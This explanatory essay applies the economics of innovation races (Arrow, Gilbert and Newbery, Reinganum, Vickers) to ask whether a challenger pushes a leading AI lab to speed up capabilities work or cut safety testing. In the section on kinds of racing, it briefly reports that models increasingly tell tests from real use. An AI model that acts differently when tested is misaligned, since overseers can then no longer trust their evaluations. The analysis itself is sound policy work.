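# Whether the threat of entry pushes a leading AI lab to race on capabilities

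## What the question asks

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for many of the same customers, and any of them can gain or lose the lead within months. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether a dominant firm innovates faster when a newcomer might displace it. The question has practical importance for AI because a new model can carry dangers that take time to find, and a leader hurrying to stay ahead of a challenger may spend less time testing for them.

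### What a frontier lab sells, and how it makes it

Frontier labs mostly sell access to models running on computers that the labs own or rent. People use the models through apps such as ChatGPT. Businesses often connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks models. Some developers, many of them Chinese, also publish their models' weights, the numerical values set during training, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models.

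The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of development. Developers collect and clean a very large amount of data. They pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, alternating between adjustments and tests until it meets their specifications. They then combine it with filters, web access and other tools, release it, and keep correcting it. These stages often overlap, and research into new methods runs alongside them. A lab can also release a model only internally, for its own staff to use.

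Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that wants to stay in front has to pay again for each generation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

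### Leader, challenger and threat of entry

The *leading lab*, or leader, is the developer whose models are the most capable or earn the most. A *challenger* is a firm that could plausibly match or overtake the leader, whether new to the frontier or already close behind. The *threat of entry* is the prospect that a challenger will take business from the leader.

That last condition separates the threat of entry from ordinary competition. A rival already in the market has taken customers, and the leader's sales and prices already reflect that loss. The threat of entry concerns customers the leader still has but could lose. The two are easy to tell apart in the textbook case, where the challenger is an outsider with no sales.

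Most frontier rivals are partly existing competitors and partly potential entrants. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra at the same list price as Claude Fable 5.2, which is ordinary competition. But OpenAI might also take the lead with its next model, and that prospect affects Anthropic much as the threat of an outsider entering the market would. OpenAI is already in the market, so "entry" here means taking the top position.

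Google shows how fast such a prospect can become real. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, when the top model had 58. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year, and in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* they wrote, "Clearly we were wrong." They still rank Google well behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the hardest work.

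Other challengers start from further back. *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, August 2026) described Elon Musk's lab and Meta as closing in with vast resources, but quoted a portfolio manager who did not think either had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The cost of computing power keeps the number of challengers small. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Musk's.

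Customers make the threat of entry more credible by staying ready to leave their current provider. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). A challenger with a better model would not have to wait years for contracts to run out.

### From price to pace

A familiar claim in economics is that the threat of competition can hold down a dominant firm's price even when the firm has no current competitors. If the firm charges far more than its costs, an outsider can enter the market, undercut it and take its customers, so the firm may keep its price low enough to make entry unattractive. The claim is strongest where a newcomer can enter and leave at little cost.

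The question is whether this extends from price to pace, so that the mere prospect of a challenger makes a leading lab advance capabilities faster than it otherwise would.

The threat of entry may affect a lab's pace differently from its prices. A firm can cut its price on the day an entrant opens for business, but developing a better model takes longer. A leader that waits to see the challenger's model may therefore respond too late, which is a reason to expect an earlier response on pace than on price. But a new model costs a great deal and partly replaces profits that the leader already earns (the replacement effect). Much of the dispute among economists is over whether that outweighs the leader's gain from keeping a rival out (the efficiency effect).

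People inside the industry often assume that the extension holds. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that commercial incentives spur on a race to the bottom. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic says in the prospectus for its public share offering that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself.

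This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from people in a position to know, but they have something to gain, whether new rules, public sympathy or investors' money. The term "competitive pressure" also doesn't distinguish rivals who are taking customers now from those who might do so next year.

### Three things called racing

The word "racing" covers at least three kinds of behaviour:

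- A lab may put more into research: money, computing power, staff.
- It may shorten the interval between releases.
- It may cut *testing time*, the time between a model being ready to test and its release or wide internal use, in which the lab assesses the model's dangers.

Pace consists of research effort and the time between releases. Testing time is separate, because a lab can change any one of the three without changing the others.

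OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, on April 23. A lab could reach that pace by doing more research or by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Releases also differ a lot in size, which a count of them would miss. In November OpenAI released new versions of two models on the same day, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) recorded a gain of five points for one and two points for the other. Neither had improved on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding ability.

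A lab that works on several models at once can release one every two months and still test each for three, so frequent releases don't have to mean short tests. A lab could also cut its testing time in half without spending more on research. And extra research may produce no release for a while, if the lab uses the results internally or saves them for a larger model.

Testing time is an imperfect measure of care, too. Automated tests can do more in a week than people once did in a month. But Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often tell a test from real use. A lab that spends as long on testing as before might therefore learn less about its models.

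### Two comparisons

The question is whether a leading lab works harder on capabilities with a challenger than the same lab would without one. This is easily confused with whether the leader works harder than its challenger, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

The answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose a leader would spend $6 billion a year on research if it had no challenger, and spends $8 billion because it has one. The challenger spends $10 billion. The leader is working less hard than its challenger, yet the threat has raised its effort by a third. Now suppose a different leader spends $10 billion whether or not anyone is behind it, while its challenger spends $5 billion. That leader works twice as hard as its challenger, and the threat has had no effect on it whatever. (The figures are invented.)

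Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These growth rates don't show that Anthropic is a leader racing to stay ahead, or what it would spend if OpenAI did not exist. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025, so some of the difference may be catching up, and growing demand could account for much of the rest.

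Leaders and challengers also influence each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader's progress spurs its challengers, both will speed up together even where the threat of entry has had no effect on the leader. Much of the economic theory of innovation races compares the incumbent with the entrant, so its results have to be adapted before they can be applied to the effect of the threat.

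### The market in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are the leading AI labs at the start of December 2026, and which one ranks first depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, Kan and colleagues' test of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law.

| Measure, November 2026 | First | Second | Best model from another lab |
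|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 |
| GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2: 16.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 10.9% |

Anthropic also had higher revenue at the end of July. Its annual rate had passed $65 billion, more than OpenAI's latest reported figure, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026). Accounting differences may explain part of that lead. Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. It seems fair to call Anthropic the leader and OpenAI its nearest challenger, though a single release could reverse the roles.

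The gap between the leading lab and its rivals varies with the difficulty of the work. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. With a 25-point gap, the stronger model wins only about 54 votes in 100. On GDPx, Google's best model scores little more than half as much as OpenAI's. A challenger can therefore be a serious threat on everyday tasks but a distant one on the most demanding tasks.

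The lead has changed often. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked highest for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. These figures overstate the turnover among labs because Epoch AI counts each new leading model as a change, even when it comes from the same lab as the last one. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, and together they kept the company in the lead for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, including some increases within the margin of error.

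Axios looked at revenue and reputation as well as test scores, and in its account the lead changed more slowly. It put OpenAI ahead until the autumn of 2025, then Google, then Anthropic by the spring, with OpenAI closing in again in April.

In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay in Anthropic's training was a real sacrifice, and a narrow gap makes that sacrifice look larger. Still, his estimate agrees with Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6–7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. The commercial gap is much larger, with China's six leading AI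 firms earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

No lab is a monopolist, although much of the theory starts from a single incumbent. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the frontier market, and a customer unhappy with one can buy a similar product from the other. The theory therefore applies more to some jobs than to others. A lab has something like a monopolist's profits to protect when only its model can do a job, but if five labs can do the job about equally well, competition has already removed most of the profit a newcomer could threaten.

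## What a leader gains from the next model, with and without a challenger

Suppose a leader expects to earn 100 from its current technology. A better technology is within reach, and the leader would earn 120 as its sole owner. If a challenger gets it first, the leader will earn 40 from the old technology and the challenger 50 from the new one. (The unit doesn't matter. Each figure is a firm's total profit over the life of the technology, before the cost of research.)

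| Who develops the next technology | Leader earns | Challenger earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The leader | 120 | 0 |
| The challenger | 40 | 50 |

Suppose a leader earns 100 now, would earn 120 with the next technology, and would earn 40 if a challenger got that technology instead. The economist Kenneth Arrow would subtract 100 from 120 and value the technology at 20 to the leader. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, writing twenty years later, would subtract 40 and value it at 80. The difference of 60 is the effect of the threat of entry.

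### A leader without a challenger

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) considered a monopolist whose market no other inventor could enter. This leader keeps its profit of 100 if it does nothing, so the next technology is worth only 120 − 100 = 20 to it. If the research cost 30, the leader would not do it. This is called the replacement effect because most of the 120 replaces profit the leader would have earned anyway. Arrow called the existing monopoly "a strong disincentive to further innovation".

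He compared this monopolist with an inventor who licenses a cheaper production method to a competitive industry, where firms sell at cost. Suppose the old method costs $10 a unit, and the number of units buyers take is 14 minus the price in dollars, so they take 4 at $10. A new method that costs $8 a unit is worth $8 to the inventor, who can charge a $2 royalty on each of the 4 units. It is worth only $5 to a monopolist, whose profit rises from $4 to $9. A method that costs $2 a unit is worth $36 to the inventor and $32 to the monopolist.

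The $2 method is a *drastic innovation*, so good that its owner can charge a monopoly price and ignore the old product. The owner's most profitable price is $8, which nobody using the old method can match. The owner of the $8 method would like to charge $11 but can't, because buyers could still get the old product for $10.

Arrow proved that the monopolist has the weaker incentive in both cases. The difference is never more than the profit the monopolist already earns ($4 here), so it matters proportionally less for bigger innovations. The replacement effect therefore gives a lab little reason to hold back a model that would multiply its earnings. It is a stronger deterrent for a firm whose new product might take revenue from a comfortable existing business, as was arguably the case for Google and its search business before ChatGPT.

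Arrow meant this result to apply to a monopolist protected from entry, not to a leader under threat. He classed a temporary monopoly, where other firms can enter with their own innovations, as closer to competition than to monopoly. A leading AI lab has at most a temporary monopoly, so Arrow's result is a guide to what the lab might do if its challengers disappeared.

### A leader with a challenger

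Gilbert and Newbery asked in 1982 what happens when a challenger can develop the same technology. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes their model as a bidding game in which each firm names the most it will spend on research, the higher bidder gets a patent on the technology, and only the winner pays.

The leader can no longer count on its 100. It earns 120 if it wins and 40 if it loses, so winning is worth 80. The challenger earns 50 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the leader can bid slightly more than 50, take the patent and remain a monopolist.

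In general, the leader outbids the challenger when

M − L > C, which is the same as M > L + C.

Here M is the leader's profit if it owns both technologies, and L and C are what the leader and the challenger earn if the challenger wins. In the example, M is 120, L is 40 and C is 50, so M exceeds L + C by 30. This difference is the efficiency effect. It equals the leader's gain from winning, 120 − 40 = 80, minus the challenger's gain of 50.

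In an earlier paper for a US Federal Trade Commission conference, published in *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis* (Salop, 1981), Gilbert explained why the condition usually holds. A monopolist with both products could run them as two competitors would and earn the same total profit, but it can normally earn more by setting the two prices together. The condition can hold even if entry raises the industry's total profit. In Gilbert's example, a challenger's arrival raises total profit from 100 to 140, but the monopolist still outbids the challenger because owning both products would bring in 150.

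This analysis shows who wins the bidding. The effect of the threat is the difference between what the technology is worth to the leader with a challenger (80) and without one (20). That difference is 60, which is the profit the leader would lose to entry (100 − 40). M drops out of the calculation because the leader's profit from winning is the same in both cases.

The threat of entry therefore makes winning more valuable to the leader whenever entry would hurt it, even if the challenger wins. Suppose the challenger would earn 90 instead of 50 because it could reach customers the leader can't. It would outbid the leader by 90 to 80, even though the threat had made winning four times as valuable to the leader.

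### From a higher value to a faster pace

The leader only has to beat the challenger's 50, rather than spend 80, so the challenger's prospects determine how much the leader spends. If the cheapest research programme that could succeed costs 30, the leader will start it only if there is a challenger. If that programme costs 60, the challenger could never recover the money, so there is no credible threat and the leader can leave the technology alone, as it would without a challenger.

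Sometimes the leader would develop the technology even without a challenger, and the threat of entry changes when it does so. Gilbert assumed that a firm can get an invention sooner by spending more. A leader without a challenger can wait for research to get cheaper. In the simplest form of preemption, a leader facing a challenger has to finish just before the earliest date at which the challenger could break even.

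Vickers found that the leader's spending depends heavily on who commits first. If the leader must commit first, it has to spend the full 50 to keep the challenger out. If the challenger must commit first, it will stay out because it expects to be outbid, and the leader can then win for almost nothing. Vickers also objected that the loser pays nothing in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, whereas firms that lose a research race can't recover what they spent. If both firms commit at once and both have to pay, no pair of fixed budgets is stable, because the firm that is behind would do better either to spend nothing or to spend slightly more than its rival. The theory therefore shows much more clearly that the leader has more at stake than how much more it will spend.

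### When the old technology becomes worthless

Now suppose the next technology is drastic. It is still worth 120 to a sole owner, but it leaves no market for the old one. If the challenger wins, it earns 120 and the leader earns nothing. Winning is worth 120 to each of them, and the bidding ends in a tie. The efficiency effect has vanished, as Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, because there is a single seller whoever wins. (When the result of research is uncertain, the tie can break in the challenger's favour, as Reinganum (1984) argued in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*.)

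The threat of entry affects the leader most in this case. The technology would be worth 20 to the leader without a challenger, and it is worth 120 with one. The two firms' bids are equal, so comparing them would not reveal this effect.

### Paying for a technology and leaving it unused

A leader may also pay for a technology that would not raise its profits, to keep a challenger from using it. Suppose the leader would earn 100 with or without the technology. With no challenger, it would pay nothing for it. If a challenger could use the technology to cut the leader's profit to 40, the leader would pay up to 60 to own it and would then leave it unused. Gilbert discusses these "sleeping patents" in Salop's volume. His example is a new design that works no better than the old one and would cost money to put into production. He argues that the case for shelving the new design is even stronger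 if it is worse than the old one.

Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale*, worked out when shelving a new product is enough to keep a challenger out. They rated the similarity of the old and new products from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A leader that shelves the new product can outbid the challenger for it only if the similarity is above about 0.83. When the products are less alike, the challenger would earn a good deal from customers whom the old product serves badly. The leader can then match the challenger's bid only by selling both products, and it may lose if it is bad at running two at once.

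So a firm can preempt rivals without releasing a product. But the shelving result doesn't carry over directly to AI, because a patent excludes rivals even if its owner never uses it, while an unreleased model doesn't stop anyone else from training an equally good one.

Scarce inputs are a closer parallel. Richard Craswell, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission who commented on Gilbert's paper, noted that the same reasoning applies to mineral deposits, labour and other scarce resources. A monopolist will pay more than an outsider for a new deposit, because owning it protects the monopoly. A leading lab might likewise protect its position without advancing capabilities, by contracting for chips or electricity it doesn't need or by hiring researchers mainly so that a challenger can't.

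A lab can also finish a model early and hold it back to release in response to a challenger, or use it internally for research. In that case, the threat of entry would speed up the lab's research without making its releases more frequent.

### A head start instead of a patent

The bidding game assumes that winning shuts rivals out, but no lab can patent a level of capability, and a lab that can't copy a rival's model can train its own. Gilbert wrote in Salop's volume that preemption is like "holding back a flood with a sieve" in industries where firms can easily invent around a patent. Arrow had already observed that using new knowledge productively reveals some of it, and that staff spread the rest when they change employers. Releasing a model also shows other labs that its capabilities are achievable.

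Craswell answered that the leader needs only some advantage from being first, whatever its source. The advantage may come from secrecy, the time it takes to copy a product, or the loyalty of early customers. But it must be large because, as Gilbert noted, preemption fails if coming second is nearly as profitable as coming first.

Suppose the technology in the running example earns money evenly over twelve months, and whichever firm comes second catches up after three. Both firms have the technology from the fourth month on, so being first instead of second is worth only the first three months' earnings. That is a quarter of 80, or 20, for the leader and a quarter of 50, or 12.5, for the challenger, so neither firm will now pay very much to win.

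Fast imitation makes the prize smaller for every lab, but the threat of entry still multiplies the leader's incentive by four. Having the technology three months sooner would be worth a quarter of 20, or 5, with no challenger, but it is worth 20 with one.

AI labs seem to be competing for head starts of roughly this length, if Amodei is right that only a few months separate the leading US companies. Loyal early customers might lengthen the advantage, but the business leaders who spoke to Axios were making sure they could switch.

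Gilbert's survey gives a different reason why a leader may be safe without a patent. If two firms with the same technology would compete all the profit away, a second firm has no reason to pay for developing it. This holds only if the second firm must pay the full development cost and expects its product to be identical. Several labs keep paying for frontier models even though a rival already has one, so they presumably expect to sell something different or to take the lead in a later round.

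### More than one way in

Gilbert and Newbery's basic model has one challenger. Adding more challengers does not change the result as long as all of them want the same patent. According to Vickers, the economist Partha Dasgupta showed that the leader still only has to bid what the technology is worth to a challenger.

When several technologies would each let a challenger into the market, the leader has to win all of them to block entry. Vickers worked through the case in which each technology is only as good as the leader's own. In the running example, blocking entry then protects 100 − 40 = 60, and winning each technology costs 50. The leader will block entry if there is one such technology, but not if there are two, because winning both would cost 100.

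The result depends on how hard the firms would compete after entry. If a price war would leave the leader and the challenger with profits of 10 each, blocking entry protects 90 of the leader's profit and costs only 10 for each route into the market, so the leader could profitably block eight routes. Fierce competition makes blocking more attractive, partly because a challenger that expects a price war won't bid much to get in.

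Every AI lab that trains its own models can enter the market independently. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power, so a leader would have to keep out four others, and do so again with each generation of models. As Vickers puts it, "a preemptor's work is never done". It seems unlikely that any lab could remain the only supplier of frontier models by outspending all the others.

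If a leader can't keep challengers out, the threat of entry may even reduce what it gains from the next model. The leader will lose some profit to entry whatever it does, so the model is worth the difference between what the leader would earn with it and without it in a shared market. Suppose the leader would earn 55 with the model and 40 without it. The model is then worth 15, less than the 20 it was worth with no challenger. If the model would instead put the leader far enough ahead of its rivals to earn 80, it would be worth 40. So when entry is certain, a challenger can weaken or strengthen the leader's incentive, depending on how much a better model helps against a rival that also has one.

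Two strong incumbents make it even harder to block a newcomer. Vickers notes that when several firms share a market, keeping a newcomer out benefits all of them, including those that spent nothing on it. If Anthropic spent heavily to discourage a newcomer, OpenAI would share the benefit, so each company has some reason to leave the spending to the other.

A leader that successfully preempts its challengers could also eventually slow down. Gilbert suggests in Salop's volume that if firms get better at research by doing it, challengers that stay out of the race will fall further behind, and the leader can then relax. He doubts that this happens often, because breakthroughs frequently come from outsiders and experienced people change jobs. The lead in AI has changed too often for any lab to have become that secure.

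### Buying the technology from the challenger

The bidding game also leaves out deals between the firms. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that a leader that loses the race could buy the patent from the winner.

Suppose they would agree on a price of 70, which is more than the 50 the challenger could earn by using the patent and less than the 80 it is worth to the leader. A leader that loses the race now ends up with 120 − 70 = 50, so winning is worth 70 to it. Winning is also worth 70 to the challenger, which would sell the patent at that price. Neither firm has a reason to outbid the other, so the one that can do the research more cheaply wins. Salant concluded that a leader that is worse at research than its challenger would never preempt it.

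His objection is about who wins. The threat still raises the value of winning for the leader from 20 to 70. But a leader that expects to buy the technology has less need to develop it, so the threat might speed up the technology's development without making the leader do any more research.

Gilbert and Newbery replied in 1984, as Vickers recounts, that if firms can bargain over a finished patent, they can also bargain over the research inputs. A leader could buy the challenger's superior inputs at the start and use them to preempt the challenger. Whether it makes more sense to trade the inputs or the patent depends on how much each deal costs to arrange.

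Vickers sided mainly with Gilbert and Newbery. He thought competition authorities would be very unlikely to allow a sale that preserved a monopoly, and that an experienced leader would often be at least as good at research as its challenger. He added that buying out one rival is futile if there are many others.

All three points apply to AI, where selling a model also differs from selling a patent. The seller of a patent gives up the right to use the invention, but a lab that sold its best model would still employ the people who built it, and they could build another. To prevent that, the leader would have to hire those people or buy the whole company.

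Training methods are awkward to sell as well, because of a problem that Arrow described: a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has it for nothing. (This is less of a problem for finished models, which a buyer can test without learning how the lab made them.)

The challenger may also be able to drive up the price of buying it off. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) studied an inventor who bargains with a monopolist over a new technology. The inventor can gain by first selling licences to other firms, even though this leaves less profit to divide, because the monopolist then knows that more licences will follow if the talks fail. An AI start-up could try the same by licensing its model to a few smaller companies before approaching the leader. On balance, buying off challengers in AI looks like a poorer substitute for racing than it is in an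 industry built on patents.

### Old customers and new markets

In the running example, the next technology raises the leader's profit by only a fifth. Frontier labs must expect much more than that from their models, given how heavily they spend on computing power.

Suppose instead that the next model would open new markets and bring a sole owner 300. It is then worth 300 − 100 = 200 to the leader without a challenger and 300 − 40 = 260 with one. The threat still adds 60, but this raises the model's value by only 30%, whereas in the previous example the value quadrupled. A leader in a fast-growing market has good reason to hurry even without a challenger, so observers who attribute its whole pace to competition overstate the effect of its challengers.

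Old models still earn some income after a new one is released. Gilbert explains that a firm with two products can sell each to the customers who will pay most for it, and he cites work by Greenstein and Ramey in which a monopolist sometimes gains more from a new product than a new competitor would. Labs already sell large, expensive models alongside small, cheap ones. This weakens the replacement effect and gives an unthreatened leader another reason to keep developing new models. But all of a lab's models share the same limited supply of chips. This constraint resembles the cost of running two products in Delbono and Lambertini's model, and it favours a challenger with only one product to run.

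The comparison between 200 and 260 may understate how much the threat of entry speeds up the leader, because it measures the value of having the model rather than of having it sooner. Suppose the model's profits arrive evenly over five years. A leader with no challenger that waits one year loses a fifth of the extra 200, or 40, and collects the rest later. If a leader with a challenger waits and the challenger takes the market for good, the delay costs the full 260. But if the leader can catch up after a year and win its customers back, the delay costs a fifth of 260, or 52, not much more than 40.

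In a growing market, a challenger's effect on the leader's pace depends largely on whether customers stay with the first lab that serves them. Businesses that use AI for a new purpose may build their software and working habits around one lab's model and then find it hard to switch.

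## When the race is uncertain and leaders get overtaken

In Gilbert and Newbery's bidding game, the firm that spends the most gets the technology. Research rarely works that way, because a lab can outspend every rival and still see one of them find the better method first. In 1983, Reinganum modeled a race in which spending buys only a chance of success, and found that a leader may do less research than its challenger. But in the same model, the threat of entry can still make that leader do much more research than it would otherwise.

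### Buying a chance of success

In Reinganum's model, a firm's spending sets its success rate, which is its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. A firm with a rate of 0.26 has about a 2% chance each month and waits a little under four years on average. Gilbert calls such research "memory-less" because the rate depends only on current spending, so past work brings a firm no closer to success. This assumption keeps the arithmetic manageable, but it doesn't fit AI labs, which build each model on what they learned from the last.

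Suppose the leader earns 10 a year from its current technology. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth 100 today if it lasts forever. The next technology is worth 200 to the firm that gets it, and it is drastic, meaning the other firm ends up with nothing. Each year, research costs 250 times the square of the success rate, so a rate of 0.1 costs 2.5 and a rate of 0.2 costs 10.

Let x be the leader's success rate and y the challenger's. W is the value of winning to the leader, L is the value of losing, and V is what the leader's position is worth today, while the race is still open. Then

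0.1 × V = 10 − 250x² + x(W − V) + y(L − V).

The left side is a year's return on V at the discount rate. The right side contains the leader's profit, the cost of its research, its expected gain from winning and its expected loss if the challenger wins.

A leader that wins gains W but gives up V, so winning is worth W − V to it. It raises its success rate, x, until the marginal cost of doing so, 500x in this example, equals W − V.

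### Why the challenger tries harder

The challenger follows the same rule, but it has no current profit, so it has less to give up by winning. When each firm chooses its best rate given the other's, the leader chooses about 0.26 and the challenger about 0.29. The leader's position is worth 70 and the challenger's 57, so winning adds 130 for the leader and 143 for the challenger.

This is Arrow's replacement effect again. It is fairly small here, since the challenger may end the leader's current income anyway, but it is enough that the leader wins only about 48 races in 100. Reinganum concluded that lasting monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

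### The same leader without a challenger

Without the threat (y = 0), the leader chooses a success rate of about 0.12 and spends 4 a year on research. With the challenger in the race, it spends 17. The threat therefore more than doubles the leader's success rate and more than quadruples its spending. The challenger spends even more, about 20.

The leader has less reason to protect its old product when a challenger may make it worthless. Because the leader might now lose everything, the value of its position falls from 138 to 70. Winning is still worth 200, so the gain from winning grows from 62 to 130, and the leader does more research until the marginal cost has risen by the same amount.

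The same reasoning holds for other numbers. A small increase in y changes V by (L − V)/(0.1 + x + y) per unit. This is negative when L is below V, meaning that losing would leave the leader worse off than it is now. In that case, a stronger challenger makes the leader work harder, provided that W stays the same.

| Challenger's success rate | Leader's success rate | Leader's research spending per year | Value of leader's position |
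|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 4 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 14 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 17 | 68 |

The initial increase in threat has the largest effect. A challenger with a success rate of 0.1 per year, which would take ten years on average to succeed alone, has more than half the effect of one three times as strong. If AI labs behave at all like this, whether a leader has any credible challenger matters a good deal, and the challenger's exact strength matters rather less.

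### When the old technology keeps its customers

Reinganum's ranking of the two firms is guaranteed only for drastic innovations. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) describes nondrastic innovation as the only case in which Gilbert and Newbery's preemption motive can dominate in Reinganum's model. For nondrastic innovations, Gilbert found plausible numerical examples in which the leader invests more than twice as much as its challenger.

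In the earlier bidding example, the leader outbids the challenger by 80 to 50. With the uncertain research described above, the challenger has a slightly higher success rate. But if a price war would leave each firm with a total profit of only 10 after entry, the leader's success rate is almost three times the challenger's.

| Next technology | Leader alone | Leader with challenger | Challenger |
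|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 0.124 | 0.260 | 0.286 |
| Nondrastic, mild competition after entry | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Nondrastic, price war after entry | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The leader works less hard than its challenger in the first two rows and harder in the last. In all three, it works harder than it would alone.

Delbono and Lambertini show that either the leader or the challenger can come out ahead even when the outcome of research is certain. Uncertainty therefore doesn't fully explain why Reinganum disagrees with Gilbert and Newbery, though economists often give it as the reason. In one of Delbono and Lambertini's examples, each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, so a firm with a cheaper production method can't profitably serve the whole market. The old method survives, which means the innovation is never drastic, and the leader can always outbid the challenger.

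AI labs face something similar when they run short of chips. A challenger with a much better model might not have the computing power to serve all the leader's customers, so some would have to stay with the leader. This makes a drastic innovation less likely in AI than a comparison of the models alone would suggest. It also weakens the leader's response to the threat, because the leader would keep some of its business even if it were overtaken.

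### When leadership keeps changing hands

Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985) models a repeated race. Each innovation is drastic, so the winner becomes the new leader and earns a monopoly profit until someone makes the next discovery. Gilbert explains that the leader again invests less than each of the challengers, who all invest the same amount. With four challengers, the leader would therefore lose more than four races in five.

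Leaders would change often in such a market, and each would do less research than the firms trying to replace it. This would not imply that leaders grow complacent or that the threat discourages them. In the worked example, the leader loses more than half its races even though it works twice as hard as it would alone.

Repetition weakens the case for a speed-up, though. The leader's effort depends on the gap between W and V. In a single race, the winner is safe afterwards, so W is 200 with or without a challenger. In a series of races, the winner soon has to defend its new position, so the threat lowers W as well as V.

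If W falls from 200 to 150 for both firms, the leader chooses a success rate of 0.18, still above the 0.12 it would choose alone. If W falls to 100, the leader chooses 0.10, so the threat slows it down. The threat speeds the leader up only if W is above about 114. W could fall from 200 to 100 if the winner expects to be overtaken later, since a profit of 20 a year is worth 200 if it lasts for ever, but 100 if the winner expects to keep it for ten years on average and get nothing afterwards. A challenger that threatens only the leader's present position will therefore speed it up, but the prospect of an endless line of challengers might not.

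The important question for AI is therefore how much of a new lead lasts. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between labs' models by changing one line of text. A frontier version's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. Rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share.

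A lead loses half its value in twelve weeks, but the market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale after a year earned about as much on the platform as before. Zhang and colleagues also separate the version from the capability that its developer carries into later versions, such as methods and experience. They estimate that this capability loses roughly 40–50% of its value a year, which is fast, but far slower than the version itself, so a lab that wins one round keeps something useful for the next.

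These figures come from buyers who can switch unusually easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the labs' own apps. Among the buyers it covers, the study suggests that a leader which stops improving will soon lose its position, so V is low without a new model. The study doesn't show how much a lab would expect to earn from that model if there were no challengers, so it doesn't settle whether the threat lowers V by more than it lowers W.

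The source of the lead may matter too. In Ofek and Sarvary's model of firms that compete over successive generations of a product, a leader that is better at research tends to invest more than its rivals and stay in front, but a leader whose advantage comes from its reputation invests less than its followers. An AI lab that leads because of its brand may therefore be easier to overtake than one that leads because of its researchers.

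### When a leader can copy its challenger

Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms that can license or imitate each other's discoveries, so the loser of a race may benefit from its rival's success. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

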